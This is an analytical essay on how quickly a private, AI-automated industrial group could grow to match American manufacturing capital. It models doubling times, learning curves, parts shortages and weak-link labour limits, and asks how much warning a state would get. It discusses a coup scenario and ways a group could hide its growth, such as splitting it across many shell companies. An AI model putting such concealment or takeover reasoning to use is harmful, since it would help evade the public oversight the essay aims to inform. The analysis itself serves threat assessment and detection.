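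A large economy cannot immediately grow at the fastest rate because it has too few machine tools and too many shops and offices. In Binder's more detailed model, American electricity generation takes about four years to double after full automation, about two more to double again, and roughly a year for each later doubling. Over those first six years, a group that already had the right mix of industries would double six times while the state doubled twice, a gain of four doublings, or a factor of 16. If both started on the same day, the group would rise from 1/5,400 of the state's capital to about 0.3% and then stay there. With a six-year head start, it would reach about 19%. To match the state, it would need a head start of 8.4 years, during which the state would have to leave its industry unchanged.

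## When the doubling time changes along the way

The calculations so far use a constant doubling time for capital. In practice, machines get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, which speeds up growth, while shortages of parts, power and workers slow it down. Depending on the assumptions, these effects can shorten the running case from 12.4 years to three or lengthen it to eighty.

### Learning curves

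In the usual form of the learning curve, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. If the cost halves after k doublings, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−1/k). For k = 3 the multiplier is 0.79, a cut of 21%.

Forethought uses such curves to estimate how fast growth would speed up. If a machine becomes twice as easy to make, the same factories turn out twice as many a year, and the growth rate doubles. The doubling time then halves after every k doublings of capital, so each doubling takes 2^(−1/k) times as long as the one before. With k = 3 and a first doubling of one year, the next three take 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 years. If the first doubling takes T0, adding up N of them gives

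total time = T0 × (1 − 2^(−N/k)) / (1 − 2^(−1/k))

In the running case, with T0 at one year, the total is 2.0 years for k = 1, 4.6 years for k = 3 and 6.3 years for k = 5. In the formula, the speed changes only at the end of each doubling. If it improved continuously, the totals would be 1.4, 4.1 and 5.9 years.

Forethought had no trustworthy data on robots. Many of its estimates for other industries come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013). Its estimates for computer chips, farming and the whole economy come from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The last column below applies each range to the running case.

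| Industry | Doublings that halve the cost | Cost cut per doubling | Years for the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% | 1.0 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 4.6 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% | 3.4 to 6.3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% | 2.0 to 8.6 |
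| Energy and farming | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | 3.4 to 8.6 |

Forethought concludes from these figures that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. This range leaves out the slowest chemical, energy and farming industries, which need ten doublings. An industrial base needs a lot of chemicals and energy, so 8.6 years is also a possible answer.

### How short a doubling can get

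By the end of the running case, the formula has capital doubling every nine weeks if k = 5, every three weeks if k = 3, and every hour and a half if k = 1. The total time also stays finite however many doublings remain. For k = 5 it never exceeds 7.7 years, by which point the stock of factories would be infinite. That is impossible, so something has to stop the doubling time from shrinking.

Forethought uses biology to estimate this floor. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Its more cautious comparison is rats, whose populations double in about six weeks in good conditions. Forethought concludes that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks.

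The comparison shows that nature can copy complicated machines that quickly, but a rat colony eats fats and proteins that other organisms have already made, so it resembles a factory that imports the parts that are hardest to make. Rats also can't produce industrial equipment such as lathes. Forethought suggests that small machines could first multiply and later switch to making more complex equipment, but nobody has designed such a system.

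Buildings suggest a higher floor. If new plants take half a year to start work, cutting the cost of machines tenfold raises the growth rate only about fourfold, for a doubling time of three and a half months. This table shows how the running case changes when the doubling time stops shrinking at a floor:

| Shortest possible doubling | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
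| 6 weeks | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 months | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

If the doubling time cannot fall below six months, fast and slow learners finish within a year of each other. Anyone who claims that a small group could match a state in two or three years is therefore assuming factories that copy themselves in weeks.

### From cheaper robots to faster growth

Past cost data may not support the acceleration formula. Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of records for each. They fitted each law to the data before a past date and compared its forecast with what happened afterwards. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, did almost as well. The two are hard to separate because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially, so experience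 and time rose together.

The historical record fits both Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative output grows, and the view that costs fall with time, because ideas arrive from science and from other industries. The difference matters for a group that wants to fit 12 doublings into a few years. Suppose an industry's output doubles every five years and its costs halve every fifteen. Under Wright's law k is 3, and the group finishes in 4.6 years. If costs fall with time, the group's growth rate takes fifteen years to double, and it finishes in 9.8 years.

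A learning curve depends on everything that manufacturers have ever made, and a new group doesn't reset the count. American and Chinese factories together hold about 14 trillion dollars of capital. Adding 5.4 trillion would raise that total by less than half a doubling, which at k = 3 would cut costs by about 10%, even though the group's own capital would have doubled 12.4 times.

The acceleration formula is therefore right only for products that hardly exist yet, such as humanoid robots or plants designed to run without people, but the data are worst for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, warns that analysts can measure a new technology's learning rate only with great uncertainty, if at all, and often don't know whether learning is local or global.

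The figures from Bloom and colleagues raise a different problem because they compare progress with research effort, not cumulative output. Keeping chip density doubling at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Reading these figures as learning curves requires the further assumption that research grows in step with production, which could be true of a group whose AI systems do its research.

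Even if robots did become much cheaper, growth would speed up by a smaller factor, because robots are a small part of industry. In the two-industry economy of machine shops and power stations, if the shops become twice as productive and the power stations don't, the capital needed per machine falls from 1.4 to 0.9 and the growth rate rises by 60%, from 0.66 to 1.06 a year, rather than doubling. However productive the shops become, the power stations limit the rate to 2.45, a doubling time of over three months.

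Research could shorten the doubling time even without gains from experience. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to transform production with the technology they invent. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating research would accelerate a transformation that automated production had begun. Forethought guesses that robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If all machinery improved at that pace, the running case would take 3.3 to 6.6 years, but the guess covers only robots.

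### The slow first doubling

A whole economy's growth starts slowly and speeds up even if technology never changes. In Binder's 71-industry model, electricity and other utilities take four years to double for the first time. If all plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, and the next two take 1.4 and 1.1 years.

The delay comes from the mix of industries. Machinery and metals have to expand first, but they start small and can double in months. Utilities are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output.

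The two-industry economy can reproduce this pattern. Suppose it has 140 machines, but only 14 belong to the core that makes machines (10 in the shops and 4 in the power stations that supply them). The other 126 make consumer goods and, for simplicity, never wear out. The core doubles every 1.05 years, so it takes 3.6 years to grow from 14 machines to 154, which brings the total to 280. The next doubling of the total takes 1.6 years and the one after that 1.3, by which time the core is nearly the whole economy. The core grew at the same rate throughout, but at first it was too small to add much to the total.

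Converting existing assets saves a few months at most in Binder's model, even though the planner can tear down buildings and reuse their components. The country has about 50 trillion dollars of fixed assets, but most are in use or, like housing, would be little help in building factories. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. A delay of several months before new plants start work raises the round-the-clock figure from 2.4 years back to about four.

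A private group can avoid the slow start because it owns no shopping centres or hospitals, so it can put its whole seed into the equivalent of the 14 useful machines. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the maximum growth rate is the same whether an economy evolves from an existing one or someone builds it from scratch. But a small seed still has to buy power, steel and chips from outside, and the group has to build those industries later, when its needs outgrow its suppliers. It also avoids the slow start only if it can get machine tools, which would be scarce if the rest of the country were trying to expand at the same time.

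### When the world runs short of a part

A small buyer hardly affects the world market, but one that doubles every year soon does. A group with capital K and growth rate g installs g × K of new capital a year. If each dollar of new capital contains c units of some part, and the group can buy at most B units a year, it reaches the limit when

K = B / (g × c)

From then on it adds the same amount every year, B / c, and stops doubling.

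Precision reducers, for example, are the robot gearboxes that Denain and Rivière expect to run short first. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots. If every $1.35 million of the group's capital includes one humanoid, as in the earlier estimate of the workplace around a robot, that supports $675 billion of new capital a year.

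At the start, with a doubling time of one year, the running case needs about 3,000 reducers a year, a thousandth of world output. At 5.4 trillion dollars it would need 16.6 million, more than five times what the world makes now. The time to reach the target depends on the group's share and on how fast the makers expand:

| Reducers the group can buy | Capital when it reaches the limit | Time to match US manufacturing |
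|---|---|---|
| All of today's world output | 970 billion dollars | 16.5 years |
| A tenth, with no expansion | 97 billion | 85 years |
| A tenth, with output doubling every four years | 450 billion | 16.5 years |
| A tenth, with output doubling every two years | never reaches it | 12.4 years |

The results vary so widely because the limit replaces exponential growth with steady additions unless the supply also grows. In the last row, the makers would have to keep growing at the same pace for the whole buildup and end with more than 70 times today's output. Denain and Rivière think a sudden jump in demand could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030, since the makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. The group could also make its own reducers, but it would then have to build another industry.

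Learning makes this shortage worse. If the group speeds up with k = 3, it ends up needing nearly 300 million reducers a year, about a hundred times today's output. The acceleration formula is therefore least believable at the end, where it saves the most time.

Servo motors would not run short. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that world output could equip about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and the group would be adding 2.8 million a year by the end, though that would leave few motors for anyone else. The supply of high-resolution encoders, a type of motion sensor, would run out at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

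Motors also need magnets. Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports in *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* that a humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kilograms of neodymium magnets. By his figures, the magnets for 2.8 million humanoids a year would take only about 3% of the world's supply of the rare-earth metals they contain, but a third of the neodymium and praseodymium refined outside China. Companies outside China produce almost none of the heavier rare-earth metals that protect the magnets from heat, and China restricts exports of those metals. A government decision could therefore limit a Western group long before the world ran out of these metals.

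A shortage of one part can push designers towards another. Chinese makers often use large motors with little gearing, which saves on reducers but uses more magnet material, while Western makers use more gearing and smaller magnets. Alden disputes that reducers are a bottleneck for Western makers. A group that knew which part was scarce could design around it. For example, ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, would work in most joints if the motors were about 30% heavier.

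Chips are harder to replace. Discussing his growth estimates, Binder accepted that growth could slow greatly if AI needs a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, but he expected falling costs to solve this before long.

### Work that stays manual

Workers can become the scarce input if machines can't do every task. If one task in 20 stays manual, output can double 4.3 times before the workforce runs out, because everyone freed from the other 19 can move to that one. If one task in 100 stays manual, output can double 6.6 times. To cover the full 12.4 doublings without hiring, the group would have to leave less than 1/5,400 of the work to people.

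Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the American economy around this problem. They call the tasks that machines can't do "weak links", because every task is essential and unlimited output of the others still gives only limited production. Their model allows some substitution between tasks, which it measures with an elasticity σ. At σ = 0, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, and higher values allow more. If people do a share m of the tasks, all tasks matter equally, and machines do the rest in unlimited quantities, the most that a fixed workforce can produce is

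(1 / m)^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what it produced by hand. The blog post Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives their σ as 0.2. One manual task in 20 then allows a 42-fold increase, or 5.4 doublings, slightly more than the simple count.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of spreading automation, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. In the very long run, growth becomes explosive if machines eventually do every task, but if people always do a few, it falls back to the slow pace at which people become more productive. The two paths look almost the same for the next 75 years.

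Their historical evidence favours weak links. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, American private business would have had essentially no productivity growth up to 2023, although machines kept improving at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. Improving machines at tasks that were already automated added little by itself. But they used ChatGPT to measure how many tasks were automated, and they warn that the paper is very preliminary and its numbers are likely to change.

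Binder answers that weak links delay rapid growth but don't prevent it, because he expects people to automate the last task before the workers freed by automation run out. His calculation also covers only industry, while the one he is answering covers the whole economy.

The two sides mostly disagree about how fast the manual share shrinks. Once workers run out, output can grow no faster than the rate at which that share falls, divided by 1 − σ. Bayesian Investor puts the automation rate in Jones and Tonetti's model at about 2% a year. If automation removes 2% of the remaining manual tasks each year, output grows about 2.5% a year and doubles every 28 years, so the seven doublings left in the running case would take almost two centuries. If the manual share halves every year, the limit never slows a group that doubles every year.

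Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links, and Bayesian Investor traces it further back, to different beliefs about how general AI will be. A century of automation by specialised machines supports the slower rate, but it is weak evidence about a machine that can learn any job. Binder's expectation that the last task would eventually be automated isn't based on data either.

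A private group can hire, an option a whole country lacks. A group the size of American manufacturing would have work for about 16 million people. If one task in 20 stayed manual, it would need to employ about 800,000, while the seed would need only about 150. If the group recruited steadily, the manual tasks wouldn't stop its growth, although wages would reduce what it could reinvest. But by the time its capital reached $54 billion, 1% of the target, it would employ about 8,000 people who could report what the factories were making.

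## Why the buildup stays small until the last doublings

In the running case, the group takes 5.8 years to reach 1% of American manufacturing capital, almost half of the 12.4 years the whole buildup takes. It adds the other 99% in the remaining 6.6 years.

Counting backwards from the end explains why. One doubling before the end, the group has half of its target. Two doublings before the end it has a quarter, and with n doublings left it has

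share of target = 2^(−n)

The last doubling therefore adds half of the group's final capital. If its capital doubles every year, the group adds 2.7 trillion dollars in its final year, as much as it had accumulated in the previous 11.4 years.

At a constant speed, the part of the buildup that the group spends below a share f of its target is

1 − log2(1 / f) / N

where N is the total number of doublings. With 12.4 doublings, the group has less than 1% of the target for 46% of the time, less than 10% for 73% and less than half for 92%. The doubling time does not appear in the formula, so these percentages apply equally to a group that doubles every six months and one that doubles every two years. The seed does matter. A group that starts with 10 million dollars spends 65% of its buildup below 1%, while one that starts with 100 billion is above 1% from the first day.

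### Year by year

Electricity use gives a sense of the seed's physical size. American industry uses roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. If the group needs as much electricity per dollar of capital, its seed draws about 21 megawatts on average. The 100-megawatt plant used as a rough check on the running case was larger because the target there was the whole grid, including homes and offices. The table assumes a one-year doubling time, and the comparisons are rounded.

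| Year | Capital (dollars) | Share of target | Electricity per year | About as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 0.02% | 0.19 TWh (21 MW) | a small steel mill that melts scrap |
| 2 | 4 billion | 0.07% | 0.74 TWh (85 MW) | a large chip factory |
| 4 | 16 billion | 0.3% | 3 TWh (340 MW) | a mid-sized aluminium smelter |
| 6 | 64 billion | 1.2% | 12 TWh (1.4 GW) | Lithuania |
| 8 | 256 billion | 4.7% | 47 TWh (5.4 GW) | New York City |
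| 10 | 1.0 trillion | 19% | 190 TWh (22 GW) | Thailand |
| 11 | 2.0 trillion | 38% | 380 TWh (43 GW) | more than the United Kingdom, less than France |
| 12 | 4.1 trillion | 76% | 760 TWh (87 GW) | Brazil |
| 12.4 | 5.4 trillion | 100% | 1,000 TWh (114 GW) | Japan |

The electricity figures are probably too low. American factories burn a lot of gas, which an electrified group would have to replace, and the fastest-growing mix of industries contains far more metal and machinery than the American mix. But if the group needed twice as much electricity per dollar, it would reach each level of electricity use only one year sooner.

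For most of this period, a straight-line forecast greatly overestimates the time remaining. In year 6 the group has 64 billion dollars of capital, half of it added in the past year. It needs another 6.4 years to match American manufacturing, but an analyst who expected it to go on adding 32 billion dollars a year would forecast 167 years. In year 9 it needs another 3.4 years, and the same method gives 19.

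### The lily pond

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome by Donella Meadows and her colleagues, made a French children's riddle famous. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond completely in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to save the pond. The lily covers only about a thousandth of the pond on day 20 and still less than 1% on day 23.

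People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they have the numbers in front of them. In an early experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people yearly figures for pollution, starting in 1970 and multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and asked for the value in 1979. Continuing the series gives about 22,000, but nine out of ten people answered less than half of that. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the 1975 answers with a simple model in which people continued the series exponentially, but typically with less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who made this mistake in the running case would expect the seed to grow to less than about 6 billion dollars in 12.4 years, instead of 5.4 trillion.

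The 1975 experiment is weak evidence on its own. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed, although researchers cite it increasingly often. Better evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when psychologists and economists could ask people about exponential growth as it happened.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, a made-up epidemic that grows from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days, or ten doublings. The students had to answer without a calculator. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days. Those told that cases grow by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, about four doublings, and those told that cases double every three days gave a median of 256,000, or eight doublings. Other students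 estimated how long the epidemic would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer was exactly right under both descriptions.

For the industrial question, this suggests giving people a doubling time and asking when the group will match the state. They are likely to make a much larger error if asked how large the group will be in ten years.

Most of the students knew about the bias but still guessed too low. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), the same two researchers report that 83% of the students given growth rates expected most others to guess too low, and 90% guessed too low themselves. Among the students given doubling times, the figures were 91% and 67%. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found in an experiment with cash incentives that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

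Memory of recent growth is unreliable too. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans online how many coronavirus cases the country had had on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46% on average. An official who remembers more factories last year than there were would also underestimate growth. In another of their studies, all participants knew the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. People who first estimated four intermediate steps gave figures for day 15 that were 173% higher than those of people who answered at once. The year-by-year table above gives the intermediate steps for the running case.

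A chart's scale also affects how well people predict exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, steady doubling is a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, a study of 521 people, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that participants extended straight-line trends accurately but often underestimated exponential ones. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, which tested 122 people during the pandemic, found that errors were worst on linear scales and late in an epidemic, and that predictions were much more accurate on logarithmic scales.

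Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged decreasing exponential series considerably less than increasing ones. An analyst could therefore report how many times larger the state is than the group. In the running case that ratio is 84 in year 6, 42 in year 7, 21 in year 8 and 11 in year 9, so readers can see the group catching up.

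These experiments are weaker evidence about governments than about voters and politicians, because an agency can calculate exponential growth. But an agency also has to judge whether the growth will continue, while the students could assume that the epidemic would keep growing at the same rate. Real industrial buildups, such as American aircraft production in the Second World War, have usually slowed down. An official who saw a group double its capital every year for three years and expected it to level off would have good precedents, but would find it hard to tell whether this case was an exception.

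### Warning time

Warning time is the time between noticing a buildup and the moment it matches the target. If the authorities notice when the group has a share f of the target,

warning time = log2(1 / f) × doubling time

The size of the seed doesn't affect how much warning remains once a group reaches 10% of the target. A group that started with 10 million dollars and one that started with 10 billion take the same time to get from there to the full target if they double at the same rate.

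| How the group grows | Noticed at 1% | Noticed at 10% | Noticed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| Doubles every year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| Doubles every 6 months | 3.3 years | 20 months | 6 months |
| Speeds up as it grows | 12 months | 4 months | 4 weeks |

The last row uses the acceleration formula, with a first doubling of one year and a speed that doubles every three doublings. The group spends 93% of its 4.6-year buildup below 10% of the target. The row assumes no minimum doubling time. If no doubling can take less than six months, the accelerating group reaches that limit long before it has 1% of the target, and its warning times match those in the third row. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. At that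 speed, a group would go from 10% of the target to parity in 23 days.

The time a state needs to act reduces its warning time. Ordinary competition law is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ruled against the company in August 2024. If the department sued a group that had 7% of American manufacturing capital and doubled its capital every year, and the case took as long, the group would match the national total by the time of the ruling. But governments can also act in days. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, within days of its release. The decision was quick because the government already considered the capability dangerous.

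What the state does matters as much as when it acts. Confiscating half of the group's factories sets it back by one doubling time, and confiscating nine tenths sets it back by 3.3. Slowing the group's growth often delays it longer. If the state restricted its supply of chips or gearboxes in year 6, so that its doubling time rose from one year to two, the group would need another 12.8 years instead of 6.4. The Swiss students could also judge the effect of slower growth when the question was about time. When they were asked how many days a country would gain by lengthening the doubling time from three days to eight, the median answer was 50, which is correct. When they were asked how many cases it would avoid, the median answer was 82,000, but the correct answer was 984,000.

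### Whether early smallness is reassuring

A sceptic can find the long quiet period reassuring. For about six years, the group in the running case has less industry than a small European country. Portugal's factories, for example, add around 35 billion dollars of value a year, which implies about 70 billion dollars of capital at the American ratio of capital to value added. The group passes that level shortly after year 6. Until then it has no territory or police and depends on building permits, grid connections and suppliers, so a court order and a few officers could close its sites.

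The same numbers can also be read the opposite way, because authorities react to size and have little time left once the group is large. In Forethought's coup scenario, the government acts only when the company is already huge, and it does so because of the company's monopoly power, not because it fears an army.

A state could notice the buildup while the group still had only a small share of its industry. Through year 4, the group looks like any owner of a few big plants. Its tax filings and electricity bills are ordinary, and its most unusual feature is how few people it employs. By year 6 it uses as much electricity as Lithuania. If it ran on its own solar panels by year 8, they would cover about 500 square kilometres, two thirds of the land area of New York City. The group could not keep that secret, and it would still have less than 5% of the state's manufacturing capital.

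The sceptic's case is weaker on whether anyone would have a reason to act. In year 8, the group would have 256 billion dollars of capital, about as much as Amazon reported in property and equipment at the end of 2024. Companies of that size attract lawsuits and hearings, but states do not treat them as military rivals. A fast-growing manufacturer also brings tax revenue and orders, so local officials would have good reason to welcome it. Binder argues that if one American state regulated automated factories away, the work would move to a neighbouring state and the permissive states would collect the profits. Being within reach of the law is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the law would have to restrain the group in every place that would like to host it.

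Davidson and MacAskill ask why the industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention given to the "intelligence explosion", a rapid self-improvement of AI software. This rough figure describes debate among researchers, not what security services watch, but it fits the view that few people are looking.

How much a late reaction hurts the state depends mostly on the doubling time. If the group doubles its manufacturing capital every year, a state that starts to respond when the group has 10% as much as it does has 3.3 years before the group catches up, and ten times as much industry to respond with. That is enough time for emergency legislation or a raid, though not for a normal monopoly case. With a six-month doubling time, the schedule is tight, and if growth accelerates without limit, the state loses almost any contest it enters at 10%. The argument that a small early share is alarming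 therefore depends on a doubling time well under a year. The argument that it is reassuring has to explain what would make a state act against a company that has broken no law.

Both arguments also assume that the group needs a large industry to be dangerous. If a force of 10,000 drones were enough, the group could be a threat in year 1, when it owns less than a thousandth of the target, and its size would give no warning. Forethought proposes a remedy that does not depend on size. It recommends substantial government oversight of any AI-driven weapons development once that development becomes powerful enough, and thinks private actors should never pursue it alone. Such a rule would give the authorities grounds to inspect a small factory.

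### Watching the growth rate

Size is a poor warning sign because it does not distinguish a threat from an ordinary large company. An agency that ranked companies by size would rank two groups with 64 billion dollars of capital each equally, even if one doubled every year and the other grew by 9% a year, like the world's stock of industrial robots in 2025. The first would match American manufacturing in 6.4 years, while the second would need more than 50 years even if American manufacturing did not grow.

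Errors in the growth rate affect the estimated date of parity more than errors in the starting size. If the agency believes the first group is half as large as it really is, it gets the date wrong by one year. If it believes the group doubles every two years when it really doubles every year, it is wrong by 6.4 years.

Measuring growth takes at least two estimates of the group's capital. If each could be off by 10% either way, two estimates a year apart could put the doubling time between nine and 17 months, and parity between five and nine years away. Estimates three years apart would narrow the time to parity to between 5.8 and 7.1 years. The agency would have to start watching when the group had 8 billion dollars of capital, which is about as noticeable as one large car plant.

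Using a high growth rate alone as a warning sign would produce many false alarms, because small businesses often grow quickly. Denain and Rivière find that robot production across all types doubles about every three years on average. A group whose capital doubled every year would stand out against that average, but makers of humanoid robots have doubled their output even faster without threatening anyone. More telling signs would be growth that continues over many doublings, a rising share of parts and machines that the group makes itself, and expansion from its own surplus.

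The group could also hide its growth rate by putting the new factories from each doubling into new companies with 1 billion dollars of capital each. By year 6 there would be 64 companies, and anyone who examined them one at a time would see no growth. The group's purchases would still double, so makers of machine tools, chips and precision gearboxes would see the growth in their order books if someone added up the orders.

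Electricity can even reveal growth in advance. If a large grid connection takes four years, a group that wants 5.4 gigawatts in year 8 has to apply in year 4, when it uses 0.34 gigawatts. It would have to ask its utility for 16 times its present supply, which would disclose its plans. The group could avoid the application by building its own power stations, but those also take time and space.

All of this works best when the rest of the economy is growing slowly. Forethought expects a stage before full automation in which AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If that took five years, the whole economy would double every 18 months, and a group that doubled every year would gain only a third of a doubling a year on everyone else. The group would catch up much more slowly and be much harder to pick out among all the other companies building factories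 as fast as they could.

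## How far the inputs can move the answer, and how to judge a claim

An error in the doubling time changes the length of the buildup by the same percentage. An error in the seed or the target matters much less, since doubling the seed in the running case removes only one doubling out of 12.4.

At a doubling time of one year, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the finish by 15 months, while a 10% error in the seed moves it by seven weeks. If the group's capital doubled every two years instead of every year, the group would need a seed of about 73 billion dollars instead of 1 billion to finish on the same date.

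A reasonable range for the seed is 100 million to 10 billion dollars, and for the doubling time, half a year to three years. Half a year is about the limit for plants that never stop, while three years would suit a solar-powered group that spends half its surplus on things it cannot make. The table gives the years needed to match 5.4 trillion dollars of American manufacturing capital.

| Seed | Doubling time 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
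|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million dollars (15.7 doublings) | 7.9 | 15.7 | 47 |
| 1 billion dollars (12.4 doublings) | 6.2 | 12.4 | 37 |
| 10 billion dollars (9.1 doublings) | 4.5 | 9.1 | 27 |

The time ranges from 4.5 to 47 years. Moving from the smallest seed to the largest cuts it by a little over 40%, while moving from the slowest doubling time to the fastest cuts it by more than 80%.

### Reporting a spread

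The two ends of that range require both inputs to be at their most favourable or least favourable values, which is unlikely. A short simulation, which fits in a spreadsheet, shows how likely the values in between are:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and set the doubling time to 0.5 × 6^u years.
2. Draw another random number v, and set the seed to 100 million × 100^v dollars.
3. Calculate the number of doublings from that seed to 5.4 trillion dollars, and multiply it by the doubling time.
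4. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results.

These rules make equal ratios equally likely, so a doubling time between six months and a year is as likely as one between one and two years. Half of the results are below 15 years, and 80% are between 7 and 31 years. About 27% are below ten years, but only 0.4% are below five.

Almost all of this spread comes from the doubling time. If the seed is fixed at 1 billion dollars and only the doubling time varies, eight in ten results still lie between 7 and 31 years. If the doubling time is fixed at 1.2 years and only the seed varies, they lie between 12 and 18 years. Work to improve the estimate should therefore focus on the doubling time.

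The results also depend on the shape of the distributions and on whether seed size and doubling time are independent, so a reader needs to know both to judge a quoted range. If doubling times are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 3 years, so that a value between one and two years comes up twice as often as one between six months and a year, the median result rises from 15 years to 21 and the share of results below ten years falls to 13%. The simulation treats seed size and doubling time as independent, although a small seed has to buy more from outside and probably grows more slowly. In the extreme case where the smallest seed always has the longest doubling time, the range containing eight in ten results widens to between 6 and 38 years.

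Every run also assumes that a self-copying seed exists and that nobody stops it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a group will own such a seed in 2035. Multiplying that by the 27% chance that the group then matches the state within ten years gives 8%, before allowing for interference.

### Six common errors

Each of these errors makes the buildup look faster than it is. The last two columns show how many years the running case takes with and without the error.

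| Error | How to recognise it | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a stock with a flow | The gap changes when quarterly figures replace yearly ones | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Using a payback period as the doubling time | The doubling time comes from a wage and the price of one machine | 1.4 | 14.6 |
| Counting robots instead of the whole industrial base | The growth figure covers robots, but the target covers factories | 6.2 | 12.4 |
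| Mistaking bought growth for self-copying | The group raises more money than it earns | 6.2 | over 100 |
| Extrapolating early speed | The record starts in the hundreds and ends before any supplier runs short | 6.2 | 17 |
| Keeping the target fixed | The state still has today's industry on the day the group catches up | 12.4 | 24.8 |

The error in the first row is comparing the seed's capital with one quarter's value added. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives both numbers needed for the second row. A robot pays for itself in six weeks, but with Binder's allowances for mining costs and construction lags, the economy that builds it doubles in about 1.2 years. The third row uses the six-month doubling of humanoid robot output in place of a one-year doubling of industry.

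Counting growth bought with outside money as a company's own is the hardest error for an outsider to spot, because the factories are real. A company whose capital rises from 1 billion to 4 billion dollars in a year appears to double every six months. But if investors supplied 2.8 billion of the increase, the company's own surplus paid for only 0.2 billion. On average capital of 2.5 billion, that is growth of 8% a year, or a doubling time of almost nine years. Subtracting outside money from the increase in capital before calculating any growth rate reveals this error.

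The fifth row assumes that a group doubles every six months for the first five doublings and every two years after that. Five doublings is about as far as today's gearbox makers could supply humanoid robots. The last row assumes that the state's industry doubles every two years.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by assuming the seven-year doubling time of the world's stock of industrial robots. At that pace the running case would take 87 years, but the pace reflects companies' decisions about how many of today's robots to buy.

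### Could one company outgrow the world?

A published claim usually includes a starting size, a final size and a period, even if the author never mentions doublings. The doubling time it needs is then

required doubling time = time available / log2(target / seed)

Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, applies this arithmetic to a single AI company. The company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then must own more physical capital than everyone else before a rival develops equally good AI. Otherwise, rivals with equal AI and more factories would gain more production experience, so their factories would improve faster.

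Davidson puts the rest of the world's capital at about 400 trillion dollars, four times yearly world output. He generously assumes the company has 1 trillion dollars of capital and nine months to catch up, so its capital would have to double about once a month. He thought this unlikely straight after AGI because he expected a doubling time of about a year.

A commenter on a forum copy of the essay was more confident. He is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, since he cites Kokotajlo's earlier post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) as his own. He thought a single company could potentially outgrow the rest of the world combined by trading with it. The company would sell software, drugs and entertainment, and spend the money on raw materials and labour to build advanced robots and factories. Once those could sustain their own growth, the company would no longer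 need the money.

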